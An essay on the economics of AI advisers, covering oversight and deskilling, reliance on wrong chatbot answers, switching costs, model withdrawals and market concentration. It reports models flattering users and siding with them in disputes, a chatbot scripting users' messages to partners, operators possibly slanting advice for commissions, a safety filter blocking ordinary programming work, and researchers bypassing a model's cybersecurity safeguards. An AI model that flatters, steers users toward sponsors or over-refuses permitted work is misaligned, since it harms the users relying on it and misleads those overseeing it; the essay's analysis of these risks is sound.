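A household that can work out which mortgage is best doesn't have to trust its adviser. But checking takes time, and the better the advice usually is, the less reason the household has to check it. Economists studied this trade-off long before chatbots existed, in a model of bosses and their subordinates.

### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are similar enough. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. A household that presses "confirm" on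 an AI agent's suggestion is in the same position as the boss.

In a simple version of the model, the best mortgage is worth B to the household. With probability E the household investigates the market thoroughly and finds that mortgage. Otherwise it relies on the adviser, which has the necessary information with probability e and then recommends a mortgage worth a share α of B. If neither of them has the information, the household gains nothing. Investigating costs cE²/2, where c measures how hard checking is (it is not the commission from the earlier section). The household's net gain is

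E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cE²/2.

The household should keep raising E until the cost of a little more checking equals the benefit, which happens when

cE = B(1 − eα).

A better-informed adviser (higher e) or a more loyal one (higher α) therefore leads the household to check less. The table shows results for B = 1. The adviser "settles" a decision when the household does not investigate and the adviser has the information.

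| Situation | Chance that the household investigates (E) | Decisions the adviser settles | Household's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser (c = 1) | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Often uninformed adviser (e = 0.5, α = 0.8, c = 1) | 0.60 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Well-informed adviser (e = 0.95, α = 0.8, c = 1) | 0.24 | 72% | 0.79 |
| The same adviser after the household's skill fades (c = 2) | 0.12 | 84% | 0.77 |
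| Well-informed adviser turns disloyal unnoticed (α = 0.4, c = 1) | 0.24 | 72% | 0.50 |
| The same, but the household knows | 0.62 | 36% | 0.57 |

The household is right to check less when the adviser improves, because its net gain rises from 0.58 to 0.79. But the operator may later make the advice less loyal. If α falls to 0.4 and the household doesn't notice, its net gain drops to 0.50, which is no better than having no adviser.

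Fading skill makes this worse, although the household would hardly notice at first. When checking becomes twice as hard, the net gain falls only from 0.79 to 0.77. If the adviser then becomes disloyal without the household noticing, the gain falls to 0.44. The household would still do better to keep the disloyal adviser, because it has become so bad at choosing alone that giving up the adviser would leave it with only 0.25.

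In Aghion and Tirole's full model, subordinates also choose how hard to work, and a boss who interferes too much discourages them. Users can't discourage a chatbot by checking its answers, so the simple version treats the adviser's effort, e, as fixed. The model can't show whether people actually check less, lose skill or miss a change in the quality of advice.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.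 Although they didn't have to use it, they consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

In the first experiment, participants scored 25 percentage points higher than unaided people when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports roughly 31 per cent accuracy with faulty advice, which implies about 46 per cent for people working alone. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that, in an experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

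People may have turned to the chatbot mainly for puzzles they couldn't solve. That would make the 79.8 per cent less surprising, but it would also mean people ask for advice when they are least able to judge it. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer, and people who feel sure have little reason to investigate. A separate study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

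Shaw and Nave then tried to change how carefully people checked. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The money and feedback may have helped a little, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy in every experiment. Across all three, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time, according to the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept a wrong answer, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on reasoning ability were more likely to resist it.

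If the chatbot raises participants' accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, they would do better on average with it as long as it was right more than three times in eight. Current assistants do far better than that on such puzzles, so these results don't show that using the chatbot was a mistake. But participants' accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's, so anyone who could change its answers could also change theirs.

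A mortgage involves far more money than a puzzle, but the British trial found little sign that higher stakes make people more cautious. Checking that a mortgage is the best available also means searching the market, which is much harder than confirming the price of the ball with a pencil.

### Losing practice

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could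 compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The margin of error for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

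The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower for the later patients. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so some other change that winter may have caused the drop.

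The detection rate with the tool on fits poorly with a simple loss of unaided skill. The Hospitalist reports that doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients. The rate before the tool arrived was 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so if the doctors had become worse only at working alone, the rate with AI should have been higher than before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for unrecorded reasons, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even with the tool on. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

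Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, in which case the decline might be easy to reverse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, calls their results "a reassuring signal". The evidence is therefore too mixed to treat the doubling of c in the model as a forecast.

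Even a real loss of skill may not matter if the AI more than makes up for it. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert wrote that one could respond to the Polish results with "who cares if more cancer is identified". The expert also gave the opposing view, that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. In the Polish data, doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate before and after the tool was introduced.

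Unlike these doctors, a household may choose a mortgage only a few times, so it has little practised skill to lose. The greater risk is that people who have always had an AI adviser never learn to compare two loans.

### Flattery that looks like good advice

The model's worst outcomes occur when advice gets worse without the user noticing. Flattery can cause this even without a sponsor, because it can make advice both less useful and more welcome.

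Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

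The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

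As in the earlier experiment with warning labels, distrust did not protect people. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply's flattery affected both groups equally.

The experiments compared only approval with disapproval, so they can't show how a flattering adviser compares with a neutral one. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. The word "dependence" in the title also overstates the evidence, because the researchers recorded what people said they would do after a brief exchange but didn't track whether they came back. Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, and newer models may flatter users more or less.

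Even so, the results suggest that an operator that depends on subscriptions might try to keep its users by telling them they are right, since these participants preferred the adviser that did so. If a household already wants to accept the job in another city, an assistant that praises the decision may get better ratings than one that asks about the cost of moving.

### Handing over judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. The researchers, several from Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: the user might form false beliefs from the conversation, let the AI make moral judgements, or let it take decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

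Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

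In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Other users told Claude "you know better than me" and asked its permission for decisions about daily routines, relationships and money.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, they found signs that people had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, had sent messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

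Two further findings are consistent with the flattery experiments. Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with such a risk also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed over the year.

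This is largely a company's study of its own product, and the company's own model rated the conversations. Claude's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so agreement within one level is a loose test. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user had once checked Claude's advice and later stopped. The study is better evidence that few conversations involve a severe surrender of judgement than of how reliance changes a person over several years.

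### What a human signature is worth

Suppose a bank has an AI recommend which loan applications to approve and requires an employee to sign off on every decision. The employee has formal authority, but whether they have real authority depends on the conditions of the job.

Aghion and Tirole show that bosses lose control when they have too many decisions to oversee or too little time for each. They mention thesis jury members who wait for the finished thesis and then usually have to accept it. In the bank, an employee who reviews 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the AI lets the bank process 200 a day with the same reviewer, that falls to 2.4 minutes.

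Requiring more signatures may not make it more likely that someone checks the advice. In the earlier table, a household that bore the whole cost of a bad decision investigated with probability 0.24. If three managers must all sign and each bears a third of the cost, each investigates with probability 0.08 at most. The probability that at least one of them investigates is then about 0.22, slightly less than if one person bore the whole cost. It is lower still if each manager counts on the other two to investigate.

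A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may add more errors than they fix. Suppose 50 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer follows right and wrong ones at the rates Futurism reported. The reviewer would correct about 10 of the 50 errors but overrule about 69 of the 950 correct recommendations, leaving the bank with about 109 wrong decisions instead of 50. Trained loan officers should do better than volunteers solving puzzles, but requiring only a signature doesn't ensure that they do.

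The bank's current reviewers probably learned the job by assessing applications themselves as analysts. If the bank stops hiring analysts, future reviewers may never have assessed an application without seeing the AI's answer first, and checking will become harder with each new group. This is a prediction from the theory, and the Polish study supports it only indirectly because it followed experienced doctors who had learned their skill before the AI arrived.

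An approval rate of 98 per cent could mean that the AI's recommendations are excellent or that nobody is reading them, so the rate alone can't show whether staff are checking the advice. The investment adviser mentioned at the start, whose staff use Claude for research, says that people make every decision before it reaches a client. To judge how well this safeguard works, we would need to know how often they investigate a suggestion and how often they reject it.

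The bank could find out by having staff assess some applications, say one in 20, before they see the AI's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the AI. The Polish centres had a similar comparison, and the fall in detection there was discovered only because the AI was off on some days. The bank could also slip in a few recommendations it knows to be wrong, as Shaw and Nave did, and count how many the reviewers catch.

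### When it makes sense to check less

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that people should check less when advice gets better. Suppose the household in the table gains a well-informed adviser but keeps investigating with probability 0.60. Its net gain is then 0.72, instead of the 0.79 it would get by checking less, so it loses about a third of the improvement to needless checking. A somewhat suspicious household should check only slightly more. If it sees one chance in five that α has fallen to 0.4, it should raise E, its probability of investigating, from 0.24 to about 0.32.

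Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They also point out that deferring to someone else can be harmless, depending on whether the result fits the facts and the person's own values.

This reply assumes that users know roughly how loyal their adviser is and will notice if that changes. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that they can't do either, because they have no access to the developer's training data, tests or plans for revising the system. In the model, the household can compare the advice with the best option only when it investigates, which at E = 0.24 is about one decision in four. If it takes out a mortgage once a decade, it will wait about 40 years on average to make that comparison. People who ask about restaurants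 every week will learn much faster whether the advice is good, so it makes sense to rely on an adviser more for frequent choices with quick results.

The reply also leaves out the later effects of not checking. A household deciding whether to check today's advice notices that skipping the check would save an evening, but is less likely to consider the practice it would miss. In the model, that practice has little value until the adviser stops being loyal, when it becomes very valuable.

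When a household checks its adviser less, other users lose out too. As the section on commissions explained, slanting advice is profitable only if the chance of detection is low enough. A household that checks its mortgage recommendation and publicises a bad one raises that chance for everyone, but it does all the work and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. It could therefore be sensible for each of millions of households to check very little, even though together they make it safer for an operator to steer them. Having a few skilled people check on everyone's behalf would take less effort than asking every household to spend more evenings comparing mortgages.

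## What makes an adviser hard to leave, and will a few companies dominate?

A household that finds out its adviser has become disloyal can switch to another, but switching takes effort. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments customers would have to make again with a new seller. Its examples include the trouble of moving a bank account, the time it takes to learn a new computer program, and the free flights travellers give up by changing airline.

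### What a user would have to rebuild

Users of AI advisers make several investments of this kind.

| Investment | What moving would involve |
|---|---|
| Stored memory | Telling the new adviser again about the loan from one's parents or the plan to buy a car |
| Connected accounts | Linking banks, health records and apps again, and setting new limits on what an agent may do |
| Learned habits | Finding out which questions the new adviser answers well and where it makes mistakes |
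| Attachment | Giving up a familiar voice that seems to understand one's problems |
| Staff training | Teaching employees to use a different tool |
| Software built on one model | Rewriting the instructions, testing the results and repeating any fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to one company's work) |

Some of these obstacles are small. A household can re-enter its salary in seconds, and around half of regular users already use a second assistant. Memory is a bigger obstacle because it builds up over hundreds of conversations, and few people could list everything their adviser knows about them. Attachment may be the hardest to overcome. The users who asked Claude's permission for everyday decisions would probably not feel better about leaving if they could take their files with them.

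Operators can also deliberately make leaving harder. Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that people who use agents in closed ecosystems may struggle to move their data, preferences or the agent's "memory". A later section covers rules that would let them do so.

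### How much worse the advice can get

Let S be the cost of switching, d the amount the user loses each month by staying instead of using the best alternative, T the number of months the user looks ahead, and k the share of the loss the user notices. Leaving seems worthwhile when

k × d × T > S.

Suppose leaving would cost the household $200 in time and trouble, and the household looks 24 months ahead. If it notices the whole loss from worse advice, it will stay until that loss exceeds about $8 a month ($200/24). If it notices only a tenth of the loss, it will stay until the loss exceeds about $83 a month. The household could then lose $2,000 over two years to avoid a cost of $200.

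| Share of the loss noticed | Months the user looks ahead | Monthly loss before leaving seems worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | $8 |
| All | 6 | $33 |
| A tenth | 24 | $83 |
| A tenth | 6 | $333 |

The $200 is invented, but the formula shows how switching costs and inattention reinforce each other. It also shows that making it easier to leave is not always enough, since a household that notices nothing (k = 0) will stay even if moving is free. Households will also stay if every adviser gets worse at the same time, because d measures the gap between a household's adviser and the best alternative.

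Savings accounts suggest that people tolerate losses they could easily discover. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), the review for the FCA mentioned at the start, reports that people in the UK keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If they could earn one percentage point more elsewhere, they would be giving up £3 billion a year. Some may value convenience or a familiar bank, but anyone can look up a better rate in a few minutes, while finding out that an adviser left the cheapest lender off its list is much harder.

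### Good deals first, worse advice later

An operator that expects to profit from users who cannot easily leave has a reason to offer them a good deal at first. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and gives the example of a printer sold below cost that needs expensive ink. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later overcharging, so customers lose nothing overall. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) call the rivalry over future customers "competition for the market" and find that it can adequately replace ordinary competition or even be fiercer than it.

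Free access to ChatGPT, on which OpenAI appears to lose money, could be a bargain of this kind. But a company that hasn't found a good way to charge its users would lose money too, so we can't infer from the losses what OpenAI plans to do later.

Even fierce competition for new users may not make up for bad advice. When a printer company overcharges a customer by $10 for ink, it gains $10, and competition may force it to return that money through cheaper printers. But suppose an adviser steers a household into a mortgage that costs $1,000 too much, and the lender pays the adviser's operator a $200 commission. If competition forced the operator to spend the whole $200 on better free service, the household would still be $800 worse off, unless the lender also passed on its gain. Bad advice usually costs the user more than it earns the operator, so the operator can't fully compensate the user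 out of those earnings.

Klemperer adds that companies may waste money on marketing when competing for new customers, and that those with enough loyal customers may not try hard to win a rival's. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off. The evidence from real markets is thinner. Klemperer found little convincing evidence about profits, although a few laboratory experiments supported the theory.

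One of Klemperer's results is more encouraging. A company that has to charge all its customers the same price can either exploit the ones it has or attract new ones, and the more customers it has, the more it gains from exploiting them. He calls this the "fat-cat" effect. Suppose slanted advice earns an operator $5 a month from each existing user but puts off 25 newcomers a month, each worth $60, for a loss of $1,500. An operator with 1,000 users would earn $5,000 from slanting its advice, so it does. One with 100 users would earn only $500, so it stays honest and attracts the newcomers. Large market shares therefore tend to shrink and small ones to grow.

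This correction works less well if the operator can treat new and old users differently. An AI operator knows how long each user has been a customer and how much its product remembers about them, so it could give newcomers excellent advice and let its advice get worse for those unlikely to leave. In the flight experiment, models gave different recommendations to users who seemed richer or poorer. None of the studies covered so far tested whether advice changes with the length of the relationship, and there is no evidence that any operator does this deliberately.

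### When the supplier withdraws a model

Users who are happy with an adviser may still have to switch if the developer withdraws the model behind it. This matters most to businesses that have built their own services on someone else's model, such as a bank with a mortgage assistant.

Developers usually give notice before they retire a model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 11 June that these models would leave its API on 11 December. After that date, software that requests one of them gets an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions stop working too. The oldest of the GPT-5 models dates from August 2025, so a bank that immediately adopted it to advise on mortgages had about 16 months before it needed a replacement, while the mortgages may last 25 years.

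The replacement can also change the bill. Suppose the bank sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million in reply.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $650 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's suggested replacement | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 |

The bank's bill could triple or fall by more than two-thirds, depending on whether Luna is good enough. To find out, the bank has to test its assistant again with Luna. If it never recorded how well the old model advised customers, it will have nothing to compare the new one with.

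Google, by contrast, began sending requests for two of its older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer models on 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but its answers and costs may change. That is more convenient than an error message but riskier for a company that gives advice, because its assistant may start recommending different mortgages without anyone on its staff deciding that it should.

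Withdrawing a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check earlier findings. OpenAI plans to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027. Researchers will then be unable to use that API to repeat the British trial of personal advice with the same model.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, disappeared within hours of a US government order. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June 2026. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and required it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone, along with a more powerful one called Mythos 5.

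Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that passes certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports complaints that the filter also caught ordinary programming tasks. One group of testers said the model's score for fixing faulty code had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently verified this.

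Few people can have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so the suspension probably did little lasting damage. An order covering a model that businesses had used for a year would have been far more disruptive. The case also shows that an operator's good intentions do not guarantee access, since Anthropic had objected to the order.

### When the supplier and the customer become rivals

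Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, lets users choose between models from several developers. On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would give it no new ones before then.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because other Musk companies had broken them. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and it gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI's reasons may have been sincere, but the decision would also have weakened a product that now belonged to a competitor. Cursor's chief executive said his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure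 for our business".

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts that OpenAI extended it on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December the company announced a new agreement. The tool, by then called Grok Build, will also get OpenAI's newest models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic passes on unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

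Cursor was in a strong position because it did not rely on OpenAI alone. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its traffic. Programmers could have kept using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A small company that had built its whole product on OpenAI's models would have had 76 days to replace them, and it would not have had an owner that OpenAI had reason to negotiate with.

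Anthropic, like OpenAI, has restricted competitors. According to the newsletter AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic limited access to Claude for another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying Windsurf. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI, after finding that OpenAI's employees had used Claude in internal tests before a major launch. These disputes all concerned tools for programmers, but a bank or an online shop would face the same risk if its AI supplier decided to offer mortgages or sell goods in competition with it.

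### Forces that favour a few large companies

A user who wants to leave also needs a good alternative, and several forces could reduce the number available. One is the cost of developing a model. If that cost is $6 billion, a company with 1.2 billion users has to recover $5 from each of them, while a company with 60 million has to recover $100. The larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Computing costs for each answer weaken this advantage because they grow with the number of users.

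Large operators can also learn more from their users. People rate answers, rephrase questions the assistant misunderstood and give up when it doesn't help, and an operator can use all of this in training. But the benefit should shrink as the data grow. If an operator wants to know which of two answers people prefer, 10,000 ratings give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and a million reduce it to 0.1. The extra data are most useful for unusual questions, which a small operator may hardly ever see. Training on users' ratings can also make an assistant more flattering, because people may rate flattering answers more highly.

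Phones may matter more than data. Almost every smartphone runs Google's Android or Apple's iOS, so each company can put its own assistant a button-press away. Mills cites Apple Pay and Google Pay as evidence that people quickly take up a service that comes with the phone. If people ask the built-in assistant to compare insurance, Google or Apple may decide which insurers it can reach, how it ranks them and what to charge them.

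Bundling works in a similar way. Klemperer explains that supermarkets stock a wide range of goods because customers would rather not visit several shops, which puts a shop that sells only one thing at a disadvantage. A specialist mortgage adviser would likewise have to be good enough to make up for the trouble of re-entering the household's details. Companies that sell office software or phones can also add an assistant to products their customers have already bought.

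Finally, a popular assistant may attract more of the businesses that make it useful, which economists call an indirect network effect. A household gains little directly when its neighbours join ChatGPT. But a bank that can afford to connect its services to only one or two assistants will choose those with the most users, and people may then prefer those assistants because their bank is there. The insurer Aviva and the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket have both launched apps inside ChatGPT. Klemperer warns that when one company owns the network, effects like these often make it nearly impossible for competitors to enter the market. Common technical standards that let any qualified assistant connect to every bank would make this advantage much smaller.

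### How concentrated the market is now

The American survey from May cited earlier implies that about 66 per cent of weekly AI users used ChatGPT, about 58 per cent used Gemini, and many used both.

These figures are shares of people, so someone who asked Gemini a single question counts as much as someone who consults ChatGPT all day. Neither the survey nor the companies' own worldwide user counts show which assistant influences more decisions.

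Still, Gemini's share is evidence against the idea that the most popular assistant inevitably takes the whole market. ChatGPT came out first and became famous, yet Google has nearly caught up with it in the United States. This suggests that an early lead in AI may not last against a giant like Google, which already had a search engine, a phone operating system and more money than almost any other company. It is weaker evidence that a start-up could challenge OpenAI.

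Concentration also varies across the industry. Mills describes the supply chain behind AI services in British retail finance, which includes four layers.

| Layer | Companies or systems Mills names | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and energy | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google | High concentration |
| Data centres and cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Scale is a bottleneck |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral | Fast-moving competition |
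| Phone operating systems | Android, iOS | Duopoly |

Google operates in all four layers, so it can offer its own assistant, built on its own model, on a phone that runs its software. A competitor may have to buy computing power from a rival.

Competition between models is the best argument against lasting dominance. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, along with hundreds of smaller variants. Competing models can also be close in ability. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as its new flagship, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so while it was trying to get the model back online, and the test covered only one narrow task.

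A business can pay much less by moving from GPT-5 mini to the newer Luna, but OpenAI's recommended replacements for several retiring models cost more per token than the models they replace. Those replacements may still be better value, so we can't tell from the price per token alone whether competition is making good advice cheaper.

Models that anyone can download also limit how far the leading companies can exploit their position. A business that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a supplier withdrawing it, and a new company can build an assistant on it without spending billions on training. The closer these models come to the best closed ones, the more they constrain the leading companies. But they don't necessarily serve users' interests better, as the repeat of the flight experiment showed.

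### Many assistants on one model, or one assistant with many models

The market for assistants can be less concentrated than the market for the models they run on. Suppose five assistants each have 20 per cent of users. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for these assistants is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If three of them run on one developer's model and the other two use models from two different developers, the index for models is 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400. ChatGPT and Walmart's Sparky are a real example of two assistants that share a developer.

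Cursor offers models from several competing developers in a single product. An assistant for households could do the same, and might send each question to whichever model was cheapest that day. Its users would benefit from competition between developers without moving the assistant's memory of them or reconnecting their bank accounts. But they would still depend on the company that ran the assistant, which would write the system prompt, choose the sources and decide which lenders to show.

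The two kinds of concentration create different risks. A dominant model maker could raise prices, cut off businesses or build a bias into the weights that reaches every assistant based on its model. The company behind a dominant assistant deals directly with users, holds the assistant's stored memory and can earn commissions. New models appear every few weeks, and a business can often switch between them by changing a line of code and testing the result. Memory, habits and a place on the phone's home screen last much longer, so companies that run assistants are more likely to keep their position than those that only supply models.

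For now, even a dominant assistant would be used for only some decisions. In the consumer survey for Mills's review, 18 per cent of the people who had looked for or taken out a mortgage or other property finance in the past year had used AI to help, though this figure is rough because only about 300 of the 5,026 respondents were in that group. The share was 8 per cent among those who had looked for car insurance and 45 per cent among the small group who had sought debt advice. People in debt are therefore among the most likely to rely on an AI adviser, and they may also be the least able to afford to leave a bad one.

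## What happens to markets when many people take the same advice?

A bad recommendation costs a household that follows it money. If millions of people receive the same one, it can also change what shops stock, what they charge and which companies survive, which affects even people who have never used an AI adviser.

### When mistakes cancel out

Prices normally carry information. If people want more headphones, the price rises and manufacturers make more. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) find that this can still work when AI systems do the buying and sometimes misjudge what their users want, under two conditions. Each buyer must be too small to move the price, and the mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Some agents then buy too many headphones and others too few, but total demand is about right.

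A shared adviser can break both conditions. If it chooses for a large share of buyers, the market in effect has one very large buyer. Its mistakes will also be correlated across those buyers.

Suppose that 10,000 shoppers each rely on advice that typically misjudges the value of a pair of headphones by $10. Treat $10 as one unit, so that the variance of each error is 1, and let r be the correlation between any two shoppers' errors. Each error then has a part that all the shoppers share, with variance r, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − r. Averaging over n shoppers shrinks the second part but leaves the first as it was, so the variance of the average error is

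r + (1 − r)/n.

| Correlation (r) | Typical error in the average | In dollars | Number of independent shoppers with the same average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $0.10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | $1.00 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | $3.16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | $7.07 | 2 |

If the correlation between shoppers' demand is 0.5, manufacturers learn no more from the demand of 10,000 shoppers than from that of two independent ones. Another million shoppers would add almost no information.

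When an adviser steers buyers toward a sponsor's product, their errors no longer average out to zero. If the adviser overvalues a sponsor's headphones by $5 for everyone, the average price buyers are willing to pay is $5 too high, however many people are buying.

Shoppers' errors were already somewhat correlated before AI advisers, because people read the same reviews and see the same advertisements. An AI adviser may also make each person's error smaller. Suppose it halves the typical error from $10 to $5 but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5. Every shopper gets better advice, but the typical error in the average rises from $3.16 to $3.54, so manufacturers get a slightly worse signal.

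### Do assistants have the same favourites?

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models 2,070 questions on ten topics. They wrote the questions to suit different kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or people who care about the environment, and recorded the first five recommendations in each answer. The table covers four topics on which all three models had the same favourite, and shows how often each model included it in its first five recommendations.

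| Topic | Shared favourite | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Electric cars | Tesla | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott | 64% | 77% | 43% |
| Universities | Stanford | 85% | 64% | 48% |

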